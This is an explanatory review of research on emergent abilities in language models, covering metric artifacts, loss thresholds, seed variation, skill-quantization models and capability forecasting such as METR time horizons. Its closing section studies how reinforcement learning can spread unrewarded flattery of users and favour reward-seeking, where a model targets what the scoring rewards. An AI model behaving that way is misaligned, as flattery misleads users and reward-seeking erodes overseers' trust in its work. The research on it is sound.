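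Havlík is equally doubtful about mechanistic explanations. Some researchers have tried to "demystify" grokking by tracing what changes inside a model. He replies that emergence was never mysterious, and that no description of the individual neurons, however detailed, would let anyone deduce the network's ability to generalise. He asserts this more than he argues for it, and the Othello work is a small piece of evidence against it. Once Nanda and colleagues had found the direction in the model's activity that represents "empty", they could explain from the first layer's weights how the model keeps track of empty squares, though this is a modest part of what the model does.

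A system can also be underivable as a whole and still have behaviours with short descriptions. In the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, a five-cell shape called a glider moves one square diagonally every four steps. Someone who knows this can predict where the glider will be after 400 steps without running the automaton, provided it doesn't run into anything. In general, though, no shortcut can replace running the automaton. Similarly, Havlík could be right about networks as a whole while Krakauer and colleagues are right about particular behaviours.

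Havlík's version gives the complex-systems argument a basis that doesn't depend on benchmark scores. But it applies to nearly every trained network, however harmless, and his own examples include recognising a cat. Developers therefore can't use it to predict which abilities will surprise them.

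## Whether jumps remain when the metric is changed

The arguments of Krakauer and colleagues and of Havlík do not depend on sudden jumps being real, but the argument in Hendrycks's textbook partly does, because it explains the smooth loss of language models as an average over many individual jumps. If the metric-artifact claim is right and scoring rules produce the jumps, they should disappear when researchers rescore the same models with a measure that changes gradually. Several groups have tried this since 2022, and some jumps remained.

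### Wei's replies

In the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei accepts that some jumps look smooth under a more lenient metric but doubts that this matters much. Someone who asks a model for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but Wei thinks that giving it partial credit would reveal little about whether the model can add, and that any rule for doing so would be arbitrary.

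This argument defends exact match well as a measure of usefulness, which Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute, but it doesn't show that the model itself changed suddenly. Wei also says that a smoother metric would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict the exact-match score, but that he has seen no substantial evidence that they can.

Better evidence that jumps remain when the metric is changed comes from the BIG-Bench task of turning phonetic spelling back into ordinary spelling, where the loss itself has a large kink. Exact-match scoring can't have caused the kink, because the loss is continuous. On an arithmetic task, by contrast, the loss was somewhat smoother than the exact-match score.

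Other critics attributed the jumps to how the graphs are drawn. The usual plots put model size or compute on a logarithmic axis, so Wei redrew one of them on a linear axis and still found a steep rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Changing the horizontal axis only moves points sideways, so it can't make a flat stretch rise. Critics also argued that the rise would look continuous if someone trained enough models of intermediate size, since one extra parameter surely can't take a model from 50% to 90%. Wei finds this reasonable, but replies that a continuous curve can still stay flat up to some size and then rise, and that the rise can't be predicted from the flat part.

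On some tasks, models get worse through several increases in size and then suddenly improve. Wei doubts that a different metric would make such a curve look smooth or predictable. Exact-match scoring, at least, can't make steady progress look like a dip, because if a model's chance of answering each question correctly rises with size, its expected score rises too. But a score can fall and recover gradually, so the dip is stronger evidence that models don't improve steadily than that their performance changes abruptly.

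### A threshold in the loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) has many more data points than the 2022 survey. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and saved a copy for testing about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. All the models had the same text, tokeniser (which splits text into tokens) and general design.

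Du and colleagues plotted scores on 12 tasks against loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes fell on nearly the same curve, so a small model that had trained for a long time did about as well as a larger one with the same loss. This helps explain why the model size at which an ability appears can change. Meta's open model LLaMA, with 13 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the MMLU exam after training on more and better-filtered text.

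On eight tasks, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, a set of math word problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then its score began to climb. At a loss of 2.2, a model typically assigns the true next token a probability of about 11% (e^−2.2 ≈ 0.11).

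To check whether scoring had caused the flat stretch, Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the correct option also began to improve only near the same loss. The Brier score improved earlier, but this turned out to be misleading. For a question with several options, they define it as

B = Σⱼ (yⱼ − ŷⱼ)²

where yⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and ŷⱼ is the probability that the model gives to option j. A lower B is better. Suppose a model always puts all its probability on option A. Its B is 0 when A is correct and 2 when it isn't, which averages 1.5 if the four letters are correct equally often. A model that always gives each option 25% has a B of 0.75. Spreading the probability evenly halves the error, but neither model knows anything about the questions. In the experiments, the Brier score did not get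 better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

This weakens Schaeffer and colleagues' demonstration that LaMDA's jumps disappear when the metric is switched to the Brier score. Du and colleagues count four tasks in the published graph and estimate that only the largest model beat chance on them. They had to guess how the scores were scaled, so the estimate is uncertain, but the general problem with the Brier score does not depend on that estimate.

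The threshold is limited evidence of a jump. Du and colleagues did not try continuous measures on the word problems, where exact match could matter more because the model has to get the final answer exactly right after writing out its reasoning. Scores also climbed gradually once the loss had passed 2.2, so the curve under the changed metric shows a bend rather than a jump. The figure of 2.2 applies only to these models, because the loss depends on the training text and how the tokeniser splits it.

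### When the random seed decides

Training normally starts from random weights and presents the text in random order. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, so two runs with different seeds can produce different models from the same data and design. Developers rarely train a large model more than once, so most scaling graphs show one run per size.

Variation between training runs can create a jump even when the average score rises gradually. Suppose that a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 0%, and that the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The average score rises steadily, from 9% to 27%, 54% and 81%. But the most common score is 0% at the two smaller sizes and 90% at the two larger ones. A laboratory that trains one model per size will almost certainly see a leap from 0% to 90% between two consecutive sizes.

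Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this pattern in small transformers, the kind of network used in nearly all language models. They trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each network size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could handle the longer sums and a group that mostly couldn't. As the networks grew, the share of runs that scored above 20% rose mostly gradually, while the most common score jumped. In a similar experiment on counting, one seed gave a sharp curve and another a nearly straight one.

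Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous measure, and the runs still formed two groups, so exact match was not the cause of the split.

One change was abrupt even across all the runs. Single-layer networks never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, and highly successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers. Success became possible at a fairly definite size but typical only at a larger one, so someone who trained one network per size would probably have overestimated the minimum size needed.

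Zhao and colleagues couldn't afford to train large language models dozens of times, so they approximated it. They took Qwen2.5, an open model, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, and retrained it with 80 different seeds on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. The results for the version with 0.5 billion parameters depended on the mixture:

| Share of MMLU questions in the data | MMLU scores across the 80 runs |
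|---|---|
| 5% | Mostly near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All around 25% or more |

In the model with 1.5 billion parameters, a 10% share was enough for every run to score around 25% or more. In the smaller model at 10%, the loss on MMLU was also split, and a statistical test gave a probability below one in a thousand that such a clear split would arise by chance. The loss on the training data formed a single smooth hump.

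Guessing on a test with four options would score about 25%, so the failed runs, which scored near 0%, had not learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer at all. The split therefore mainly reflected the answer format and only partly the knowledge that MMLU is meant to test. The threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU might have a similar cause, but the format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format.

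Larger networks do not always produce more similar results across training runs. In an experiment on English grammar, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn sentences such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which depends on sentence structure, and a superficial rule based on word order. Networks with three layers scored around 70% on sentences that distinguished the two rules, so they followed neither consistently. With six layers, most runs consistently followed the correct rule and scored 100%, but some consistently followed the word-order rule and scored 0%.

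The counting experiment may also explain why some of Wei's curves fall before they rise. At some sizes, average accuracy dropped because a smaller share of runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. A dip in a published curve may therefore reflect a lower chance of a successful run rather than a loss of ability.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to ordinary language models. Two of the experiments required networks to go beyond their training data, and results on such tests are known to vary most between seeds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a comparison by van der Wal and colleagues in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages of training across seeds, although some runs differed substantially. Still, a single run per size can't show whether a jump came from the extra parameters or from luck.

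### How abrupt skills can add up to a smooth loss

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned the idea that a smooth average can conceal abrupt changes into a mathematical model. They suppose that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network either has a given quantum or lacks it. Networks learn the most useful ones first, and the frequency with which the quanta are needed follows a power law. If each prediction needs exactly one skill, the share of predictions that need skill number k is

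pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. Let the loss on a prediction be b if the network lacks the skill and a if it has it. After the network has learned the first n skills, its average loss is

Lₙ = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …) ≈ a + (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

This is a power law in n. For example, let α = 0.3, b = 3 and a = 1, so that learning a skill raises the typical probability of the right token from about 5% to 37%:

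| Skills learned | Predictions whose skill is missing | Average loss | Loss on predictions that need skill 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 1.84 | 3 |
| 100 | 21% | 1.43 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 11% | 1.21 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 1.11 | 1 |

The part of the average loss above 1 halves with every tenfold increase in the number of skills learned. Skill 50 matters in only about one prediction in 640, so when the network learns it, the average loss falls from 1.526 to 1.523, a change too small to notice on a graph. On a test containing only problems that need skill 50, the loss drops from 3 to 1 all at once, even though loss is a continuous measure.

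Michaud and colleagues relate skills to scale by assuming that each skill takes up the same number of parameters. The number of skills is then proportional to the number of parameters, and the loss falls as a power law with the same exponent, α, in both. If learning a skill also takes a fixed number of examples, rarer skills require more training text, and the loss falls with the amount of text as a power law with a smaller exponent, α/(α+1).

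The model also explains why some benchmarks jump and others don't. A score rises sharply if the benchmark depends on one skill, or on several that networks learn at about the same scale, and gradually if the skills it needs are spread along the list.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each input specified a subtask and gave 100 binary digits, and the network had to determine whether the sum of three of those digits, a different three for each subtask, was odd or even. Some subtasks came up much more often than others, and their frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. As networks got more neurons or more data, they learned individual subtasks suddenly, roughly from the most to the least common, while the average loss fell along a power law. The researchers had built the separate skills into the problem, so the experiment shows that the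 explanation can work but not that it holds for language.

The evidence from real text is mixed. Michaud and colleagues compared models from the Pythia family, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it fell at several. They suggest this is because most predictions draw on many skills at once. Gradual learning would produce the same curves, and they acknowledge that it may be the simpler explanation. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete. They also note that the sudden drops on single tokens could be noise, since they had only one run per size.

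They then tried to find the skills directly. They grouped 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well by which parameters affected the loss on each token. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The power law implied that group size should fall with rank with an exponent of about −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the agreement is loose. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the quantization model predicts well how fast loss falls as parameters increase, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with more training steps.

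The model simply assumes that skills arrive abruptly. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified models of learning, describes a proposal by Nam and colleagues for why they might. In networks whose layers multiply one another, each skill follows an S-shaped curve during training. The network with two weights, a and w, from the previous section shows the effect. If the weights are equal, its output u = aw changes at the rate

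du/dt = 2u(2 − u)

When the output u is tiny, so is its rate of change. Starting from 0.001, u takes 1.35 units of time to cover the first tenth of the way to 2, and 1.10 more to reach nine tenths. If u starts from a millionth, the first tenth takes about 3.1 units, and the rise from there to nine tenths still takes 1.10. The output follows a smooth equation throughout, but its rise looks more like a jump as the starting value shrinks.

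### Hidden jumps in small transformers

If the smooth loss averages over abrupt changes, researchers should be able to find those changes by splitting the loss into parts. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra did this with small transformers in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025). They tracked changes during training, not across model sizes, so their results are only indirect evidence about the jumps in the 2022 survey.

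Researchers trained a network with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers, then clustered the digits of the answers by how the loss on each digit changed over time. The clusters mostly matched the digits' positions in the answer, but they did not separate digits that required carrying a 1 from those that didn't. In the best cluster for carrying, only 51% of the digits involved a carry.

Kangaslahti and colleagues then split each change in the loss further, by the direction in which the network's parameters had moved. A single digit may benefit from several skills learned at different times, and this split can separate them. After this split, carries made up 97% of the best cluster. In some clusters, the part of the loss for one direction dropped suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same digits changed smoothly. A 40-million-parameter network trained on Wikipedia had similar clusters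 for grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

The choice of metric can't explain these drops, because the method uses only the loss. But the method also searches many directions for patterns, and it counts a "hidden breakthrough" when a curve's point of greatest acceleration comes after the average loss has flattened. Even a gentle curve has a point of greatest acceleration. The separation of carrying from other addition therefore supports the claim that the skills are distinct better than the count of breakthroughs supports the claim that the breakthroughs are sharp.

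Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, claim to see a sharp change in the text a model writes. They trained a network with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five random seeds. Around epochs 230 to 250 (an epoch is normally one pass through the training text), the average length of its correct words began to climb from about 1.5 characters to 2.5, and the variety of its misspellings peaked and then fell sharply. The loss curves showed nothing unusual.

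Hong and Hong argue, unconvincingly, that their measures escape the criticism by Schaeffer and colleagues because the measures are continuous. They counted a word as correct only if it matched one in the training text, which is a form of exact match. They also had the model write its most probable character each time, so a tiny change in probability could turn "yo" into "you". A sudden improvement in whole words alongside a smooth change in loss is what we would expect if the jump were an artifact of the metric.

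### Which jumps the scoring explains

The choice of metric explains a jump well when the test requires a long, exact answer and the loss on that answer falls smoothly. It can also produce a jump on any single multiple-choice question, and on tests that use BLEU or ROUGE to compare wording. GPT-3's three-digit addition is a mixed case, because scoring by exact match steepened the curve but the loss on these sums was also falling unusually fast.

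The choice of metric does not explain the kink in the loss on phonetic spelling, or the point at which Du and colleagues' models began to do better than guessing on MMLU. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends further checks for such cases, including sorting the questions by difficulty, varying the prompts, removing the solved examples and looking for changes inside the network that come before the jump. Du and colleagues changed the metric but did not report these checks for MMLU, so their evidence is good but incomplete.

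Scoring also doesn't explain the differences between seeds. One network can add 40-digit numbers while another of the same size can't, and the gap remains under a continuous measure. The jump is real in the sense that the two networks differ, but attributing it to size alone may be a mistake. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers can't yet tell in general whether a real jump in behaviour also reflects a sudden change in a network's mechanism, partly because many small, gradual changes in a network's parts can together produce a sharp change in what it does.

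## Whether abilities can be predicted before a larger model is trained

Even if every jump in scores turned out to be an artifact of the metric, developers might still not know what their next model will be able to do. Wei and colleagues had ruled out only simple extrapolation from smaller models' scores, and since 2023 several groups have proposed better methods. How well they work depends on what someone wants to predict, which may be any of these:

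- the average loss of a larger model
- its score on a task for which a test already exists
- the date when models will reach some level of ability
- abilities or tendencies that nobody has thought to test for

Scaling laws already predict the loss fairly well, so most of the newer research concerns scores on known tasks.

### The forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early success. The company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting curves to smaller models built in much the same way, none of which used more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Before training had finished, it also registered a forecast of how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems.

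A model's pass rate q on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass the problem's tests. OpenAI found that, averaged over a group of problems, the logarithm of the pass rate roughly followed a power law in compute C:

−(average of ln q) = αC^−k

Here α and k are positive constants. Suppose a small model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, so −ln q is 6.9, and each tenfold increase in compute halves this number. After a thousandfold increase it is 0.86, a pass rate of 42%. The small model would probably have scored zero on an ordinary test, but someone who had measured its one-in-a-thousand pass rate could have predicted the 42%. The forecast is sensitive to k, though. If k were 10% lower, the predicted pass rate would be about 35%, and if it were 10% higher, about 50%.

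OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the group OpenAI published in detail and nearly as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The method needs small models that solve each problem at least occasionally, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. It therefore cannot predict performance on problems that small models never solve. OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, for example, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Earlier models had got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

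### Measuring a very low score

Hu and colleagues extended the approach in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023). Their method, PassUntil, detects progress that an ordinary test records as zero. A model attempts a problem repeatedly until it has succeeded r times, where r is set in advance. If this takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K.

The relative uncertainty of the estimated pass rate is about 1/√r, where r is the number of successes, so 100 successes give a precision of roughly 10% however rare success is. Rarer successes take more attempts to collect. At a true pass rate of one in ten thousand, 100 successes take about a million attempts. The resolution is unlimited in theory, but in practice a researcher needs attempts that take little compute and an automatic way to check them.

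Before training a model with 2.4 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used these measurements to predict how well it would write code. They reported that the prediction was off by only 0.05%, but the model was about one seventieth the size of GPT-3.

They also found tasks on which performance improved continuously but faster than a standard scaling law allows. Fitting the law to small models would have produced forecasts that were too low for the larger ones. Better measurement can therefore remove the apparent jump while forecasts remain wrong. They considered whether such curves arise because a task has several steps that must all succeed, as in the p^L formula, and concluded that this could not explain the shape.

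### Predicting one ability from others

Most researchers can't afford to train a series of models for every forecast. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan and colleagues instead used about a hundred existing models. They collected the models' scores on standard benchmarks and summarised them with principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a few numbers. Three numbers captured about 97% of the differences between the models, because a model that is good at one of these benchmarks tends to be good at the others, with a few systematic exceptions.

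Ruan and colleagues then assumed that the score on any further task follows an S-shaped curve:

score ≈ h / (1 + e^−(β·S + b))

S is a model's summary numbers, β is the weight of each one in this task, b is an offset and h is the highest possible score. The curve is nearly flat at the bottom, so weak models can all score close to zero even as their summary numbers rise steadily. The small differences between their scores are enough to fit the curve.

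They tested this on four BIG-Bench tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. Curves fitted to weaker models predicted the scores of stronger ones well, even when all the weaker models did poorly at the task. Predictions from training compute alone were much worse, probably because the same compute produces different amounts of ability in different model families. The method also predicted how GPT-4 would do as an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps) from models weaker than GPT-3.5. Programming skill had a large weight in these forecasts.

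This is good evidence that the abilities in the 2022 survey were foreseeable in principle, but weaker evidence that anyone could have foreseen them at the time. Ruan and colleagues calculated the stronger models' summary numbers from those models' own benchmark results, so they were predicting some of an existing model's scores from its other scores. For a model that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster has to estimate the summary numbers first. Ruan and colleagues found that these numbers rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute within each model family, so a forecaster can estimate them, but the estimate adds another source of error. On the arithmetic tasks, they also had to move the dividing line between weak and strong models because the usual one put too many nearly perfect models among those used for fitting, and a real forecaster couldn't have known to do that.

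### Finetuning models that still guess

None of these methods helps much with a task on which every existing model guesses at random. A forecaster might try to predict the task score from the model's loss. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a method by Chen and colleagues that predicts the loss from compute, then uses a small neural network to predict the score from the loss. If scores on a task start to rise at a certain loss, as Du and colleagues found for MMLU, the scaling law gives the compute a model needs to reach that loss. But researchers found that threshold by training models that crossed it, so the threshold is unknown for a task on which every model's loss is still above it.

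*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) uses small models to predict how capable a model must be before it begins to succeed at a task. Finetuning is extra training on examples of a particular task. A model that guesses when it sees a few examples in its prompt may do better than chance after finetuning on thousands of them, and with more examples, even weaker models can do so. Snell and colleagues finetuned small models on different amounts of data, recorded where performance began to rise for each amount, and fitted a formula, which they call an emergence law, to how that point shifted with the amount of data. Extending the formula down to the handful of examples in a prompt gives the point at which a model without finetuning should begin to succeed.

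"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" checked its method on four tests where larger models already succeed, including MMLU and the GSM8K word problems, and then applied it to APPS, a difficult set of programming problems. In some cases, the method correctly predicted whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would do better than chance.

A fourfold increase in compute is a small step, equal to about twice as many parameters and twice as much text under the Chinchilla rule. The largest GPT-3 model used more than thirteen times as much compute as the second largest, so an emergence law fitted on models up to the second largest could not have predicted the abilities of the largest. The method also requires someone to collect a set of finetuning examples beforehand.

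Still, finetuning can reveal information about small models that their test scores don't, and this bears directly on the complex-systems argument. Flat scores had suggested that small models lack the ability altogether. If a little finetuning brings it out, the small model probably already had much of what the task needs. With large amounts of finetuning data, however, the model may be learning the task from the data, so the result is only suggestive.

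### Where the prediction is lost

These successes are not typical. Extending scaling laws to downstream tasks has proved "substantially noisier and less reliable" than predicting the loss, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026).

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found one reason that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. They studied how a model's raw probabilities are turned into a score, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. The calculation starts with the log-probability the model gives the correct option among all the text it might write, and converts it into an ordinary probability. It then divides this by the total probability of the listed options, and finally checks whether the correct option has the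 largest share. At each stage, they measured how closely the result for a question correlated with training compute. The correlation weakened as the calculation went on, because the later stages compare the correct option with the wrong ones.

A made-up question with two options shows how this happens:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option, out of all possible text | 0.10 | 0.20 |
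| Loss on the correct option | 2.30 | 1.61 |
| Probability of the wrong option, out of all possible text | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Correct option's share of the two | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Points | 1 | 0 |

The larger model assigns more probability to both options, since either is a plausible way to continue, and less to irrelevant text. Its loss on the correct option improved as a scaling law might predict, but it now gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster would also have to predict the probability of each wrong option, which depends on the wrong options the test includes. Schaeffer and colleagues think it may be possible to find scaling laws for the wrong options.

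A continuous metric can still be hard to predict. The correct option's share of the probability assigned to the listed options is continuous, but it is already much harder to predict than the loss. This changes how one should read the earlier dispute about metrics, in which Schaeffer recommended continuous measures in 2023 as a way to make performance predictable.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published results on 46 tasks to see how often downstream scaling laws fit. On 18 of them (39%), performance improved regularly as the loss fell. On the others, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, was too noisy to read or showed no trend. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to the set-up, such as measuring the loss on a different body of text, could change the pattern completely.

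The 39% includes only tasks that follow one simple kind of curve, so the other 61% may still be predictable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no single formula can cover tasks that improve, level off or decline. Instead, it trains a neural network on the records of many earlier training runs to predict the rest of a curve from its beginning. The network's inputs are a model's accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens, whose differences an average would hide. Over 66 tasks, its predictions of accuracy were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped scaling laws. It also worked on model families that were not in its training data.

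These errors are small, but the method needs the first part of each accuracy curve, so it is most useful to a developer who is partway through a training run and deciding whether to continue. An average error can also hide sudden jumps, which matter most here. If 65 tasks change little and one jumps by 60 points, a forecaster who misses only the jump has an average error of less than one point.

*Prescriptive Scaling* estimates an upper boundary instead of an exact score. Only the best models at a given level of compute reach this boundary after all their training. Two models with the same compute can score very differently, so the boundary may be steadier than any single result. A developer worried about a dangerous ability may also care more about the highest plausible score than the most likely one.

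When a model's success at a task depends on the random seed, even a perfect formula based only on size and data can only give the probability that the model will succeed.

### Dates and time horizons

Governments and companies often want to know when AI will be able to do something, rather than how much compute it will take. The date depends on how models improve with scale, how fast companies buy computers, and whether somebody invents a better way to train models.

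The most widely used trend of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers pay skilled people to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long each task takes them. They then have an AI agent attempt the same tasks and fit a curve to its results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

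Here t is the time a task takes a person, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the chance of success is one half.

The time horizons of the best models rise along a regular exponential curve when plotted against release date. In January 2026, METR (2026) noted that the original data showed horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. By November, they were doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

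The trend is regular, but extending it from March 2025 would have given a forecast for November 2026 that was too low by a factor of nearly four. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, one hour would have grown to about 7 hours over that period. At one doubling every four months, it would have grown to 32. The measured figure was 27 hours, much closer to the faster rate, though the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

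Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar change of pace in other measures of AI ability. The research group fitted several kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The cause was reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before they answer, and a trend based on data from before these models existed could not account for them.

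In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra of METR published a forecast for the end of the year. Her median guess was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a figure between about 15 and 40. Within weeks, a new model had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead, if anyone could still measure it. The November figure of 27 hours is closer to her original forecast. This doesn't settle which forecast was better, because the year isn't over and METR had replaced the tasks she had in mind.

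Much of the difficulty comes from measurement. The 12-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because the task set contained few tasks that long. In January, METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. Later in the year, it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable until it had harder tasks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too long or too short. Multiplying every horizon by the same number raises or lowers the trend line without changing its slope, but a predicted date depends on the line's height as well. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2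 doublings, which would move the date by a little over four months at the current pace. Uncertainty about the pace matters more. From 27 hours, a horizon of 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work, is nine months away at the current rate and eighteen at the old one.

Cotra also doubts that the scale is still meaningful for tasks that long. Few tasks intrinsically take a year, and most large software projects can be divided into pieces that people work on in parallel. If AI agents could divide up projects well enough, models that reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep a project of almost any size going. She thinks this probably won't work fully, because people on a long project benefit from understanding the whole project. Either way, a straight line on METR's graph might correspond to a sudden change in what companies can use AI for.

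A time horizon is an average over more than a hundred tasks, so even an exact prediction of it, like a prediction of the loss, would reveal little about which particular tasks a model could do. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

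METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check, though its November update added some that call for judgment, such as designing a new test for AI models. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. But the newest models had moved from clearly below METR's standard to around the borderline within a year. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Exponential growth in one area is therefore weak evidence about when models will reach a threshold in another.

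### Abilities nobody has tested for

All of these forecasts start from a test, and nobody has a method for listing what a planned model will be able to do. The work of Ruan and colleagues offers some help, because if a few numbers explain most differences between models, an untested ability will often improve along with tested ones. But a forecaster still has to think of an ability before predicting it, and the abilities most likely to surprise people are those that don't follow the general pattern.

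Some researchers have started with the narrower question of how training a model for one thing changes it in other ways. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes how a group finetuned models to show more or less of each of 24 behavioural tendencies and measured what happened to the others. The group invited outsiders to predict the results before releasing them, which makes this a stricter test than most in this field. The best outside entry, Quine, ranked the effects with a correlation of 0.36, where random guessing gives about 0 and noise in the data limits anyone to about 0.85. Quine left 672 predictions blank, and counting these as predictions of no effect lowers its score to 0.28. People can therefore predict side effects of training better than chance, but not well.

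Other work looks for the mathematics behind such side effects. Reinforcement learning has a model produce many answers and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the spread of a trait under this kind of training follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form it is

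change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / (average of w)

For each answer, z measures the trait and w is the factor by which training multiplies the answer's probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user. The scoring rewards only correctness, but the flattering answers are correct more often. Training therefore multiplies their probability by 1.1 and the probability of the other answers by 0.9. The covariance is 0.05 and the average of w is 1, so flattery rises from 50% to 55% of answers. Soubki and colleagues call this spread of an unrewarded trait hitchhiking. In language models trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, their estimates closely tracked how traits changed.

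The equation predicts only the next step, using measurements of the current model. It also can't predict that a new trait will appear. If no sampled answer shows the trait, z is zero for every answer, so the covariance is zero and so is the predicted change.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses a similar question, which is what pressures in training make some traits more common. Van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research propose a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, that measures these pressures separately, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly verbal. They checked the framework on several reinforcement-learning set-ups.

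One of its predictions about a model that has not been trained yet is that, with the same total compute, training on a wider variety of tasks should favour strategies that work on all of them. One such strategy is reward-seeking, which means working out what the scoring rewards and doing that. Suppose a model has a special trick for each kind of task, reward-seeking starts out a million times rarer than any trick, and each rewarded step multiplies a strategy's odds by 1.1. If all 200 steps use one kind of task, its trick and reward-seeking grow equally, so reward-seeking stays a million times rarer. If the steps are divided equally among four kinds, each trick grows for 50 steps and reward-seeking grows for all 200. Reward-seeking then gains a factor of 1.1¹⁵⁰, or about 1.6 million, on every trick and overtakes them.

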